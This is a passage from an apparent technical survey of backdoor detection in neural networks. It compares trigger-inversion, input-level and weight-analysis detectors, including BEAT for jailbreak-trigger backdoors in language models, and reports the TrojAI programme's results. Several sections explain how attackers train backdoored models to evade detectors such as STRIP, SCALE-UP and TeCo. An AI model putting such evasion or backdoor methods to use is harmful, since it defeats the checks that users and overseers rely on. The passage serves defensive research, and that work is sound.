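Source-specific triggers, like those in the cover-image attack described earlier, are harder for Neural Cleanse to find because it searches for a patch that works on images of every class, and a trigger may work only on stop signs. *DeBackdoor* (Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2025) reports a comparison, with most of the figures taken from earlier work. Neural Cleanse detected 75% to 100% of models whose patch worked on every class, depending on the dataset, but only 0% to 23% of models whose patch worked on one class. Wang and colleagues proposed running a separate search for each pair of source and target labels and showed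 that this worked on a digit model. For 43 traffic signs, that means 1,806 searches instead of 43.

Triggers that alter the whole image can evade Neural Cleanse because of how it measures size. A pattern blended into a 32-by-32 image at 10% strength has a mask size of about 102, over six times that of a solid 4-by-4 square, although it may be harder to see. In the same comparison, Neural Cleanse still detected 68% to 100% of models with blended patterns that worked on every class, perhaps because training on such a pattern leaves smaller patches that also work. It detected only 13% to 51% of models whose trigger was a colour filter.

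A poor reconstruction of the trigger also makes the repair ineffective. Mirzaei, Taghavi and colleagues (2025), in *DISTIL*, tested a backdoor whose trigger makes tiny changes to colour values throughout the image. Retraining with the patch from Neural Cleanse lowered the attack success rate only from 99.8% to 97.6%.

Some attacks compute a different trigger for each image, so there may be no single patch to find. Abbasi and colleagues conclude that reconstruction methods in general work on reusable patches but work poorly on triggers that change with each image. In tests by Mirzaei and colleagues on one such attack, Neural Cleanse correctly classified between 52% and 58% of models as backdoored or clean.

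### Small shortcuts in clean models

The method can also make the opposite error and flag a clean model in which one label happens to be easy to reach. If the digit 7 in the invented example had a mask of 55 instead of 20, its index would be 2.4 and the method would flag it, even though the mask is more than half the typical size.

Accidental shortcuts can be much smaller than that. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, examined 56 downloaded models that they had no reason to think anyone had attacked. For each one, they found at least one input change that reliably caused a particular wrong answer. In VGG16, a standard image classifier, a patch covering 0.9% of the picture made the model give 93.8% of 50,000 test images the same label. A planted trigger they used for comparison covered 4.6%.

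The main cause they identified was the make-up of the training data. The shapes of the classes can have a similar effect. Popovic and colleagues found that the most successful triggers in clean digit models tended to lead to the digit 8, because a few added strokes make many other digits look something like an 8.

Tao and colleagues call these shortcuts "natural backdoors" and consider them as dangerous as planted ones, since an attacker can use either. That view is reasonable when deciding whether to put a model in a car, and the same remedy can apply. Retraining removed the natural backdoors they studied and lowered accuracy by less than two points. The view is less helpful when deciding whether a supplier planted a backdoor, because a small mask doesn't show where the shortcut came from.

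The search-and-compare procedure is still in use. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) applies it to CLIP, a model that matches images with text, after an outside firm has adapted the model for a customer. It reconstructs a trigger for each class and looks for an outlier. This takes about 1,000 unlabelled images, which don't have to come from the model's task. Other successors dropped the comparison between labels or changed where they search.

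### DeBackdoor: searching by query

Popovic and colleagues designed DeBackdoor for a developer who receives a model as a sealed program or an online service, has only a few clean images and can't train comparison models. The developer can't see the weights, so gradient descent is impossible. DeBackdoor still needs the model's probability for every label, which many services don't reveal.

The developer chooses a target label and a broad type of trigger, such as a patch, a blended pattern, a colour filter or a warping of the image. The search starts with a random trigger of that type and repeatedly makes a small change, such as altering one pixel of a patch or moving the patch. It keeps changes that improve the trigger. Early on, it also keeps many changes that make the trigger worse, but it does so less often as the search continues. This technique, called simulated annealing, helps keep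 the search from getting stuck on a mediocre trigger.

The search can't simply use the ASR as its score. With 32 test images the ASR moves in steps of about three percentage points, and most small improvements change no label at all. Popovic and colleagues therefore use a smoothed version:

$$\text{cASR} = \frac{1}{b}\sum_{x}\frac{1}{1+e^{-\lambda\,\delta(x)}}$$

Here $b$ is the number of clean images and $\delta(x)$ is the probability of the target label on the triggered image minus the highest probability of any other label. The parameter $\lambda$, unrelated to the one in Neural Cleanse, sets how sharply the score changes as $\delta(x)$ crosses zero. As $\lambda$ grows, the score approaches the ordinary ASR.

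DeBackdoor flags a model if it finds any trigger that scores above 95%. It evaluates each label separately, so a backdoor with many targets can't prevent detection by shifting the median. For a source-specific trigger, the developer runs the search on images from one class at a time. In the comparison with Neural Cleanse, DeBackdoor detected 88% to 100% of models with a patch that worked on one source class, and its lowest detection rate for any type of trigger was 74%. It wrongly flagged at most 4% of clean models.

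The 95% threshold doesn't suit every trigger. In one version of an attack that hides faint, learned noise in the image, the best triggers DeBackdoor found averaged 59.3% in backdoored traffic-sign models and 10.2% in clean ones. Popovic and colleagues report a perfect ROC-AUC because every backdoored model ranked above every clean one, but a 95% threshold would have missed most or all of the backdoored models. They suggest lowering the threshold in such cases. A developer with a single model and no clean ones for comparison has little basis for deciding how far to lower it.

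The developer must also limit the size of the trigger. Some of the patches planted in the digit models were 10 by 10 pixels on a 28-by-28 image, large enough to change which digit the image shows. Allowing triggers that large made clean models look vulnerable too, and the ROC-AUC for patches was 0.9 on the digit models, compared with 1.0 on the other datasets.

Popovic and colleagues compare DeBackdoor to antivirus software, which can miss an attack that doesn't resemble anything on its list. *Checkerboard* (2026) describes such an attack, which uses a faint pattern across the whole image as its trigger and which neither DeBackdoor nor Neural Cleanse detected. DeBackdoor can sometimes detect an attack that is only similar to one on its list. It detected several attacks with triggers that varied from image to image, because training had also left the models with fixed triggers that worked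 on any image.

A search takes about a minute per label on one graphics processor, so a patch search over 43 traffic signs takes roughly 43 minutes. The number of queries could be a bigger obstacle. With 32 images per step and 10,000 steps per label, the same search sends nearly 14 million images to the model, which a commercial service might charge for or block.

### DISTIL: reconstructing a trigger without data

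Neural Cleanse and DeBackdoor both search for changes to real images. Mirzaei and colleagues argue that searches that can change every pixel freely often produce adversarial noise, which fools clean and backdoored models alike. Their method, DISTIL, searches with a diffusion model, which generates images by turning random noise into a picture in a series of small corrections. They used one that OpenAI had trained on about 64 million images.

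For each pair of source and target labels, DISTIL starts the generator from noise and uses the suspect classifier's gradients to steer each correction towards a picture that the classifier scores as more like the target and less like the source. It also adds random noise at each step to disrupt patterns that work only if every pixel is exactly right. If the finished picture doesn't get a high enough probability for the target label, DISTIL tries again, up to five times.

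The tester then adds the picture, $\delta$, to other images from the source class and measures

$$S = \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\,p_{\text{target}}(x+\delta) - p_{\text{source}}(x+\delta)\,\big]$$

A score near 1 means the picture makes the model classify almost every source image as the target. The model's overall score is the highest score of any pair.

DISTIL reconstructs a trigger without images from the classifier's task, but it needs such images to compute the score, so a tester with no data could not complete the published procedure. *Practical Detection of Trojan Neural Networks* (2020) had already described an attempt to work without data, using a detector that could start from an image of pure noise. DISTIL also requires white-box access, and Mirzaei and colleagues tuned its settings on models already known to be backdoored or clean. With fixed settings, accuracy fell by 2.5 to 7 points.

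The generator seems responsible for much of the improvement. On one group of models with up to 130 classes, DISTIL's accuracy was 83.9% when the researchers gave it clean images. Accuracy fell to 57.4% when they removed the generator and optimised the pixels directly.

DISTIL classified 88.5% of models correctly on average on a public collection of backdoored classifiers covering eleven types of attack. Its accuracy ranged from 81% to 95% across individual attacks and datasets, compared with 39% to 77% for Neural Cleanse. K-Arm, an older inversion method, did better than DISTIL in several rounds on models from the TrojAI programme, where most triggers were patches.

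These comparisons come from researchers promoting their own methods, and the results don't always agree. Mirzaei and colleagues found that Neural Cleanse classified 76% of models correctly in the BadNets test on small photographs. Popovic and colleagues reported that it caught 90% of backdoored models with no false alarms on the same dataset, with a similar patch attack. The two groups used different networks, which may explain part of the gap.

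According to the supplement to *DISTIL*, checking every pair of labels took 14.4 hours per model on the group with up to 130 classes. A faster version, which pairs each target only with the class least like it, took 0.2 hours and was about five points less accurate. Mirzaei and colleagues also adapted DISTIL to object detectors, which locate things in a picture as well as naming them. It classified 63.7% of those models correctly, compared with 54.3% for the best of the other methods.

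## STRIP and SCALE-UP: checking each input to a model in service

The methods in the previous section search a model for a backdoor, usually before anyone relies on it. An input-level detector checks each input to a model in service, without knowing or reconstructing the trigger. It makes several altered copies of the input, runs them through the model and compares the outputs. A trigger that works on almost any image should also work on most of the altered copies, so the label stays the same even when the rest of the image has changed a lot. An ordinary image's label usually changes once the alterations are strong enough.

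### STRIP: blending in other images

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, superimposed clean images on each incoming image, one at a time. In their example, the model assigned various labels to a handwritten 8 when it was blended with other digits. When the 8 carried the trigger, a small square in the corner, the model labeled every blend as 7, the attacker's target.

STRIP measures this with entropy. If the model gives label $i$ the probability $y_i$ for the $n$th blend, and there are $M$ labels and $N$ blends, the score is

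$$H_n = -\sum_{i=1}^{M} y_i \log_2 y_i, \qquad H = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} H_n$$

Entropy is zero when one label has all the probability and highest when all labels are equally likely. STRIP flags an input if its average entropy $H$ is at or below a threshold. The defender needs the model's probabilities and a small set of clean images, but not the weights.

In an invented example, a network sorts signs into stop, speed limit and warning. The defender takes two versions of a stop sign, one clean and one with a sticker, and blends each with the same four clean images. The probabilities are in the order stop, speed limit, warning.

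| Blend | Clean sign | Entropy | Sign with sticker | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.57 | 0.01, 0.98, 0.01 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.50, 0.25, 0.25 | 1.50 | 0.005, 0.99, 0.005 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.25, 0.50, 0.25 | 1.50 | 0.02, 0.96, 0.02 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 0.10, 0.80, 0.10 | 0.92 | 0.01, 0.98, 0.01 | 0.16 |
| Average | | 1.12 | | 0.17 |

The formula scores each blend separately, so it measures how evenly the model spreads its probability across labels, not whether the top label changes from one blend to the next. A model that gave every blend a different label with 99% confidence would also score low, and STRIP would wrongly flag the input.

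### Setting the threshold from clean inputs

A defender who has never seen the trigger has to set the threshold using clean inputs alone. Gao and colleagues computed the entropy of many clean images, treated the results as a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and chose the point that cuts off the share of false alarms they would accept. For 1%, the threshold is

$$\tau = \mu - 2.33\,\sigma$$

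If clean signs in the invented example have a mean entropy of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.3, the threshold is 0.30. The clean sign passes and the sign with the sticker fails.

A defender with plenty of clean images can sort their scores and set the threshold at the one that cuts off the lowest 1%, without assuming that the scores are normally distributed. With 1,000 clean images, this is the tenth-lowest score, and the true false alarm rate could be between about 0.5% and 1.7%.

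Gao and colleagues tested 2,000 clean and 2,000 triggered images for each of five combinations of model and trigger. CIFAR-10 is a standard set of small photographs in ten classes.

| Model and trigger | Mean entropy, clean | Threshold for 1% false alarms | Triggered images missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, small square | 0.196 | 0.026 | 1.85% |
| Handwritten digits, heart | 0.189 | 0.0235 | 0% |
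| CIFAR-10, small trigger | 0.97 | 0.28 | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, large trigger | 1.11 | 0.38 | 0% |
| German traffic signs, small trigger | 0.53 | 0.081 | 0% |

The paper's text puts the miss rate below 1% in every case, but its table gives 1.85% for the square. For the trigger with no misses in 2,000 images, the rule of three puts the miss rate below about 0.15%. Some misses may be harmless, since in one photograph classifier most of the triggered images that got past STRIP had failed to set off the backdoor.

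STRIP also handled some cases that are difficult for Neural Cleanse. It made no errors when the trigger was a semi-transparent Hello Kitty picture covering the whole image. With ten triggers that each targeted a different label, it missed at most 0.1% of triggered images at a false alarm rate of 0.5%.

Checking the blends adds computation to every query. For the traffic-sign model, ten blends were enough, and checking an image took 6.1 milliseconds on top of the 4.6 milliseconds for the prediction itself. Running the blends in parallel would shorten the wait but use the same amount of computation.

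### What 1% means at a million queries a day

A detector with a 1% false alarm rate that checks a million queries a day raises about 10,000 false alarms a day, or one about every nine seconds. If one query in 100,000 carries the trigger, the model receives ten triggered queries a day. Even if the detector catches all ten, only about one alarm in 1,000 is real.

For half the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to 0.001%. In the invented example, that puts the threshold 4.3 standard deviations below the mean, at −0.28. Entropy can't be negative, so the detector would never flag anything. Gao and colleagues had the same problem on the digit model with the square trigger, where a false alarm rate of 0.05% required a negative threshold. Real scores may not follow a normal distribution that far from the mean, but checking a rate of 0.001% would take about 300,000 clean images.

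Whether 10,000 false alarms a day are acceptable depends on what happens after an alarm. A face recogniser at an office door can take a second photograph, while a car approaching a junction can't wait for a person to review the image. Rejecting flagged inputs is a form of repair, but it leaves the backdoor in the model.

### SCALE-UP: multiplying the pixel values

Many online services return only a label, without the probabilities that STRIP needs. Guo, Li and colleagues (2023), in *SCALE-UP*, designed a detector that works with labels alone. It builds on an earlier finding that brightening a trigger doesn't weaken it. The defender doesn't know where the trigger is, so SCALE-UP brightens the whole image. It multiplies every pixel value by 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11, capping the results at the maximum brightness, and counts how many of the copies keep the original label:

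$$\text{SPC}(x) = \frac{\text{number of copies with the same label as } x}{\text{number of copies}}$$

SPC stands for scaled prediction consistency. If a stop sign keeps its label in two of the five copies, its SPC is 0.4. If the model labels a sign with a sticker "speed limit" in the original and all five copies, the sign's SPC is 1. SCALE-UP flags inputs with an SPC above a chosen threshold.

With five copies, the SPC can take only six values, which limits the choice of threshold. If 6% of clean images keep their label in all five copies, the defender has to accept at least 6% false alarms or flag nothing. Images in some classes also keep their label more often than others when brightened. A second version of SCALE-UP corrects for this using clean images from each class, 100 per class in the main experiments.

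Guo and colleagues report ROC-AUCs but no error rates at a fixed threshold, so their results don't show how many false alarms a service would get. The average ROC-AUC over six attacks was 0.933 on CIFAR-10 and 0.909 on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes. Without the clean images, the averages were 0.928 and 0.905. The check made predictions only about 5% slower, because the researchers ran all the copies through the graphics processor together.

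Guo and colleagues also prove that a backdoored model keeps giving the target label as the image gets brighter, but the proof applies to a simplified mathematical model of a neural network and to training data in which poisoned images are nearly as common as clean ones. In the experiments, only 5% to 10% of the training images carried a trigger, so the measurements are better evidence than the proof. The choice of alteration matters, since the average ROC-AUC on CIFAR-10 fell to about 0.73 when they replaced brightening with random noise.

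Guo and colleagues found that SCALE-UP can fail on simple tasks, such as recognizing handwritten digits and German traffic signs. This may be because models learn these images so thoroughly that their predictions for clean ones also stay the same when the images are brightened.

### TeCo: comparing kinds of damage

*Detecting Backdoors During the Inference Stage Based on Corruption Robustness Consistency* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduces TeCo, a detector that measures how unevenly an image's predicted label holds up under different kinds of damage. TeCo damages each image in 15 ways, including noise, blur, fog and compression, at severities from 1 to 5. For each kind of damage, it records the lowest severity that changes the label, or 6 if the label never changes. The score is the standard deviation of these 15 numbers.

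A clean image tends to lose its label at a similar severity whatever the damage. A trigger may survive fog at any severity but disappear with slight blurring. Here is an invented example with five kinds of damage:

| | Noise | Blur | Fog | Contrast | Compression | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 0.49 |
| Triggered image | 6 | 1 | 6 | 6 | 2 | 2.23 |

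TeCo needs only the model's predicted labels and can run without any clean images. Liu and colleagues tested it on five image datasets, four network designs and seven attacks, and the average ROC-AUC was 0.943. Much of that score comes from using varied kinds of damage, since the average was only 0.78 with the three kinds of noise alone.

TeCo's error rates are high for a busy service. On CIFAR-10, with one standard network, it flagged an average of 12% of clean images and missed 4% of triggered ones. On the traffic signs, with a different network, it flagged 9% and missed 3%. These results use the best threshold for each attack, which a defender would not know. When the researchers chose the threshold using a patch attack on CIFAR-10 and applied it to the other six attacks, TeCo flagged 15% of clean images and missed 5% of triggered ones. A service receiving a million queries a day would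 get about 150,000 false alarms at that rate.

A defender with no data can use a fixed threshold of 1. With this threshold, TeCo classified about 79% of images correctly on average, in test sets that were roughly half triggered. Using 50 clean images to set the threshold raised this to about 90%. TeCo may need up to 75 extra predictions per image, compared with five for SCALE-UP.

### Triggers that defeat the detectors

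STRIP assumes that the trigger works on any image, including a blend of two. The table below shows how the ROC-AUC changes when that assumption fails. Guo and colleagues compared STRIP with SCALE-UP, and Liu and colleagues compared it with TeCo. All rows are for CIFAR-10 except the last, which is for traffic signs.

| Trigger | STRIP, SCALE-UP study | SCALE-UP | STRIP, TeCo study | TeCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
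| Fixed patch | 0.989 | 0.971 | 0.790 | 0.911 |
| Slight warping of the whole image | 0.475 | 0.925 | 0.395 | 0.915 |
| Faint pattern computed for each image | 0.498 | 0.945 | 0.364 | 0.868 |
| Visible pattern generated for each image | – | – | 0.283 | 0.905 |
| Patch that works on one source class | 0.617 | 0.971 | – | – |
| Trigger that moves every class to a different label | – | – | 0.393 | 0.775 |

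Blending probably destroys a slight warp. It also changes the image that a per-image trigger was made for. Abbasi and colleagues describe a per-image attack that trains a second network to generate a new trigger for each image, so a trigger copied from one image won't work on another. The ROC-AUC of 0.283 is worse than guessing because the triggered images had higher entropy than the clean ones.

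Blending in an image from another class can stop a backdoor with a source-specific trigger from working. Gao and colleagues found that the entropies of clean and triggered images still differed for such a trigger, but a defender would need some triggered images to use that difference. A trigger that moves every class to a different label causes a similar problem, because the label still depends on what else is in the picture.

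Results vary between research groups. In tests by Huang and colleagues, STRIP reached 0.955 on the attack with generated triggers, also on CIFAR-10. Huang's group poisoned 0.3% of the training data, while Liu and colleagues poisoned 10%, which may explain part of the difference.

SCALE-UP and TeCo handle more kinds of trigger, but SCALE-UP works only if the model has learned the backdoor very strongly. Two attacks weaken that learning by adding correctly labelled cover images to the training data. Huang and colleagues tested SCALE-UP on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and measured ROC-AUCs of 0.40 and 0.33 against these attacks and 0.99 against an ordinary patch.

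An attacker who knows which detector the defender uses can also train the model to evade it. Gao and colleagues did this against STRIP by blending triggered images with other pictures, giving the blends random labels and adding them to the training data. Clean and triggered images then had similar entropies, and the ASR was still 99.95%. The entropy of clean images rose above 3 bits, when about 1 would be normal and the maximum for ten labels is 3.32. A defender could notice this only by comparing the entropy with a typical value, because a threshold set from the model's own clean inputs would already reflect the increase.

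Guo and colleagues trained a model to give brightened triggered images their correct labels, which cut SCALE-UP's ROC-AUC to 0.467, but a little random noise stopped the resulting backdoor from working. Liu and colleagues also tried to evade their own detector, TeCo. With a patch trigger, the attempts that reduced TeCo's ROC-AUC to between 0.58 and 0.67 also cut the ASR from 95% to 74% or less. A faint per-image pattern worked better on CIFAR-10, where TeCo's ROC-AUC fell to 0.59, the ASR stayed near 92% and clean accuracy dropped by about three points. The same approach did not work on the traffic signs or on a set of photographs with 100 classes, where TeCo's ROC-AUC was still 0.91.

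### When the model has no backdoor

The tests so far used backdoored models. On a clean model, as the first section noted, TeCo and SCALE-UP do no better than guessing, so Huang and colleagues recommend testing the model first. They got similar results with other triggers. With the warping trigger, for example, TeCo's ROC-AUC was 0.93 on a backdoored model and 0.44 on a clean one, and SCALE-UP's was 0.78 and 0.42.

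On a clean model, the harm comes from false alarms rather than a low ROC-AUC, because the "trigger" does nothing there. When Liu and colleagues took TeCo's thresholds from a backdoored traffic-sign model and applied them to a clean one, TeCo flagged about 55% of clean images, which would be 550,000 a day at a million daily queries.

Much of this depends on where the threshold comes from. If the defender sets it using clean inputs to the model in service, as with STRIP, the false alarm rate should stay near 1% whether or not the model has a backdoor. On a clean model, all 10,000 daily alarms would still be false. Where the false alarm rates of clean and backdoored models do differ, Liu and colleagues suggest testing the model by running a batch of clean images through it and treating an unusually high false alarm rate as a sign that it is clean.

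### BPROM: testing the model first

Huang and colleagues propose their own test, BPROM, for models that the tester can only query. It uses visual prompting, which adapts a trained model to a new task without changing its weights. The tester shrinks each image from the new task, surrounds it with a border of pixels, and adjusts those pixels until the model classifies the new images as well as it can. In a backdoored model, the target class lies next to every other class in the network's internal representation, since the trigger can move any image there. Huang and colleagues argue that this distortion makes the model harder to adapt to a new task.

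BPROM has three steps:

1. The tester trains about 20 small comparison models on clean images from the suspect model's task, half of them with a planted backdoor.
2. The tester tunes a border for each comparison model and for the suspect model, using a separate set of photographs. The suspect's weights are hidden, so its border has to come from trial and error.
3. The tester runs some of the new photographs through the adapted comparison models and trains a classifier to tell the backdoored ones from the clean ones by their output probabilities. The classifier then judges the suspect model.

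BPROM needs the model's probabilities, while SCALE-UP and TeCo need only labels. BPROM also takes longer to set up. Training 20 comparison models took 4.8 hours with one common network design.

In the main experiment, Huang and colleagues used 30 clean and 30 backdoored models. Although the comparison models contained only patch backdoors, BPROM achieved a perfect ROC-AUC on CIFAR-10 for all eight attacks in the main table, including warping and generated triggers, and averaged 0.983 on traffic signs. Even with no false alarms among 30 clean models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 9.5%.

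Some of the paper's other results are weaker. On CIFAR-10 models with a blended trigger in 5% of the training data, the ROC-AUC was 0.607, although it was 1.000 in the main experiment with the trigger in only 0.3%. When the researchers used pictures of house numbers as the new task for traffic-sign models, BPROM did no better than chance at detecting the warping trigger, with a ROC-AUC of 0.500. The text and tables also disagree on the average for one network on Tiny-ImageNet, which is 0.899 in the text and 0.979 in the table.

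Huang and colleagues acknowledge that BPROM is poor at detecting backdoors that move every class to a different label. STRIP also does badly on these, so using BPROM first and STRIP afterwards would still leave them hard to detect.

### Cleaning the image, and checking text

*Beyond Small Patches* (2026) describes TRIM, a black-box method that tries to clean a suspicious image so that the service can still answer the query. TRIM divides the image into regions, reconstructs the suspicious ones and checks whether the prediction changes. If it does, TRIM treats those regions as part of the trigger and replaces them before the model gives its final answer. TRIM needs no clean images or knowledge of the trigger. A large change in the prediction could also mean that TRIM has altered the object itself, so the model can still give the wrong answer for a cleaned image.

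For text classifiers, Gao and colleagues suggested replacing random words instead of blending images. If most replacements miss the trigger, the label should stay the same. *Design and Evaluation of a Multi-Domain Trojan Detection Method* (2019) extended STRIP to text and audio in this way, with a different kind of alteration for each. A chatbot is harder to check because it writes free text, so there is no fixed list of labels over which a detector could measure entropy.

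BEAT, a 2025 detector for language models, looks for a change in behaviour instead of unusual stability. *Persistent Jailbreak Backdoor Attack* (2026) tests a new attack against BEAT and describes how the detector works. BEAT keeps a harmful request as a probe. A safe model should refuse the probe both alone and when it is attached to an ordinary user's prompt. If the user's prompt contains a trigger that turns off the model's refusals, attaching it changes the answers to the probe. The defender samples several answers with and without the user's prompt, measures how far apart the two sets are, and raises an alarm if the difference is large.

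BEAT needs no access to the weights, and the trigger doesn't have to survive any damage to the prompt. But its probe reveals only backdoors that affect how the model answers harmful requests. A trigger that made the model write insecure code might leave its refusals unchanged.

These checks also take much more computation than they do for an image classifier. If BEAT sampled ten answers for each prompt, a service with a million queries a day would have to generate ten million extra answers daily. *STAR* (2026) argues that such repeated queries are too slow and expensive for live services. It proposes a detector for attacks hidden in the prompt that corrupt a model's step-by-step reasoning. These attacks leave the weights unchanged, so testing the model in advance would not find them. For backdoors in the weights, a defender with white-box access can avoid the extra queries by monitoring the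 internal activations while the model produces its normal answer.

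## The TrojAI programme: detectors tried on thousands of models

Most of the results so far come from researchers who planted backdoors in models and then tried their own detectors on them. TrojAI, a US government programme, gave those two jobs to different teams. IARPA, the agency that funds research for the US intelligence services, invited proposals in 2019, and work began the following year. Contractors wrote the detectors. A test team centred on the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) trained the models, kept some of them hidden and ran the detectors on those.

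According to Reese and colleagues, the testers built 19,264 models for the challenge rounds, and roughly half had a backdoor.

| Domain | Models | Typical task |
|---|---|---|
| Text (smaller models) | 6,882 | judge the mood of a review, pick out names, answer questions |
| Image classification | 6,790 | name a traffic sign pasted onto a street scene |
| Computer security | 2,568 | spot malware in PDF files, Android apps or network traffic |
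| Reinforcement learning | 1,912 | steer an agent through a simulated world |
| Object detection | 918 | locate and name the things in a picture |
| Large language models | 194 | write free text |

The language models had up to 9 billion parameters. They made up 1% of the collection but took up a quarter of its storage. Training them from scratch would have cost too much, so the testers fine-tuned public models.

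The backdoors varied as much as the tasks. Some image triggers were coloured polygons, and others were filters that changed the colour of the whole picture. In one object detector, a patch on a zebra stopped the model from detecting that zebra, though it still detected the others. In a simulated grid, an agent that normally avoided lava walked into it after seeing five lava squares arranged in a cross. Lava was placed at random in the grid, so this trigger could also appear without an attacker.

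### How a challenge round worked

*Trojan Detection Evaluation* (Majurski, Juba and colleagues, 2020) described the plan early in the programme, which was to build reference models and then run other people's detectors on a hidden set. For each round, the testers published a training set of models labelled as clean or backdoored, and kept back a test set and, in most rounds, a further holdout set. Each team packed its detector into a self-contained program and could upload it at most about once every 12 hours. NIST ran the program on a machine with no network connection, and the program returned a probability that each hidden model had a backdoor. The teams never had access to the hidden models, so they could not solve the task by studying a model's outputs by hand.

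The training sets shrank from 1,656 models in one March 2021 round to about a dozen in the language-model rounds of 2024. The testers wanted detectors that could work from very few examples.

At first they ranked detectors by cross-entropy. If $p$ is the detector's probability and $y$ is 1 for a backdoored model and 0 for a clean one, the loss for that model is

$$-\big[\,y\ln p + (1-y)\ln(1-p)\,\big]$$

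A detector that always outputs 0.5 has a loss of 0.69. Giving a clean model a 0.9 probability of having a backdoor produces a loss of 2.3, and giving it 0.999 produces a loss of 6.9, although an owner who rejects every model above 0.5 would wrongly reject it either way. In the August 2020 round, one detector had a ROC-AUC of 0.71, clearly better than guessing, but an average loss of 6.19. Teams learned to avoid extreme probabilities and spent a lot of time adjusting the rest. The programme later switched to ROC-AUC, which depends only on how the detector ranks the models.

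### Reading the weights

Weight analysis looks for traces of a backdoor in a model's parameters without running the model. One simple version uses only the last layer of a classifier, which has a row of weights for each label. The layer scores a label by multiplying its row by the features that earlier layers computed from the image. In most designs those features can't be negative, so a row with unusually large positive weights gives its label a high score for many kinds of image. If a backdoor works on images of every class, its target label tends to have such a row.

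The tester adds up each row and checks for an outlier. In an invented example with ten labels, nine sums range from 2.0 to 3.0 and the tenth is 6.0. Dixon's Q-test divides the gap between the outlier and its nearest neighbour by the full range, which gives (6.0 − 3.0) / (6.0 − 2.0) = 0.75. The usual 95% cut-off for ten values is about 0.47, so the tester would flag the label. The natural variation between rows depends on the design, and Reese and colleagues suggest setting the cut-off from known clean and backdoored models, if available.

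Other teams trained classifiers to recognise backdoored weights. One team summarised each layer with simple statistics, such as the smallest, largest and average weight, and with singular values, which measure how much the layer stretches its input in different directions. It then trained a standard classifier, such as a random forest, on these values from the training models. The ROC-AUC was 0.99 for PDF malware detectors, Android malware detectors and the first grid-world agents, and scanning took ten to twelve minutes per round.

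The same approach reached only 0.75 on the object detectors of February 2023, which are much larger. In a small network, a backdoor has to use weights that the network also needs for its ordinary task, so it changes them noticeably. A large network with an easy task has spare weights, and a backdoor can be made from many tiny changes to them. Reese and colleagues found that detection got worse as models grew, but they caution that larger models also produce more statistics, so the classifier needs more training examples.

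The order of the neurons also makes networks hard to compare. If two neurons in a layer swap places and take their connections with them, the network gives exactly the same answers, but its weights are in different positions. Networks trained from scratch have their neurons in unrelated orders, so comparing them weight by weight is of little use. To address this, one team sorted the weights in each layer by size. On models from a 2022 public competition, this raised the ROC-AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 for one group of digit classifiers and from 0.44 to 0.90 for traffic-sign classifiers.

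Models fine-tuned from a common original keep its weights in the same order, so the tester can subtract the original's weights and examine what changed, as Khilar did. Sorting the weights of such models can make detection less accurate because it discards their positions. For one image network fine-tuned this way, sorting lowered the ROC-AUC from 1.0 to 0.80.

### Searching for the trigger

The programme's other main strategy was trigger inversion, the kind of search that Neural Cleanse introduced. The search itself needs no collection of labelled models, and it can produce a working trigger as evidence, while weight analysis gives only a score. Its main drawback is that it is slow. The August 2022 round had a limit of ten minutes, but existing methods took about 50 hours on average to scan one object detector because they had to check every pair of classes and many possible positions.

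Teams saved time by abandoning unpromising searches early. K-Arm works on one label at a time, usually picking one whose patch is already small or is shrinking fast. It makes some choices at random so that it also tries labels whose patches shrink slowly at first. K-Arm cut scanning time by 62% to 99% compared with two earlier methods. ODSCAN, a method for object detectors, first tries to change every box the model draws, then concentrates on the boxes that respond most. It takes a few hundred seconds per model.

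For text models, a method called DBS gets around the problem that words can't change gradually. It starts from a blend of the whole vocabulary, which has 30,522 entries in one common model. Each entry $i$ has an adjustable score $z_i$, and its share of the blend is

$$w_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Gradient descent can adjust the scores smoothly, but it may settle on a blend of words that fools the model and doesn't correspond to any word someone could type. The temperature $T$ controls how evenly the words are blended. With three words scored 2, 1 and 0, a temperature of 1 gives shares of 67%, 24% and 9%, while a temperature of 0.25 gives the first word 98%. The search would get stuck on the wrong word if the temperature were low from the start, so DBS varies the temperature and lowers it as the search nears a solution.

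PICCOLO, another method for text, finds likely trigger words instead of trying to recover the whole trigger. It then checks whether the model is unusually sensitive to any of them. On 3,839 text models, about half of them backdoored, its ROC-AUC was around 0.9.

### Results by round

The table gives ROC-AUCs from Reese and colleagues. Where several teams used trigger inversion, it shows the lowest and highest results. The last column shows the best result for weight analysis.

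| Round | Trigger inversion | Weight analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Images, June 2020 | 0.91 | – |
| Images, August 2020 | 0.71–0.91 | – |
| Images, December 2020 | 0.65–0.92 | – |
| Images, February 2021 | 0.61–0.93 | – |
| Mood of a text, March 2021 | 0.94–0.95 | – |
| Mood of a text, April 2021 | 0.79–0.94 | – |
| Names in a text, May 2021 | 0.83–0.92 | – |
| Question answering, September 2021 | 0.84–0.92 | – |
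| Mixed text tasks, January 2022 | 0.75–0.92 | 0.77 |
| Object detection, August 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Images, September 2022 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| PDF malware, December 2022 | – | 0.99 |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| Grid world, July 2023 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Question answering, August 2023 | – | 0.97 |
| Random grid world, August 2023 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Android malware, November 2023 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
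| Network traffic, February 2024 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Language models, April 2024 | 1.00 | – |

Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach, particularly for the larger models in later rounds. The table supports this for the February 2023 object detectors, but weight analysis did better on the September 2022 images. It is also doubtful that the perfect grid-world scores in the middle column should count for trigger inversion, because the detector that achieved them measured how strongly each part of an agent's view affected its choices and did not reconstruct a trigger.

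The trigger inversion column covers only rounds in which the method gave acceptable results, so it makes the programme look more successful than it was. In an August 2024 round on models that analyse Windows malware, only five submitted detectors reached 0.7, and they averaged 0.72.

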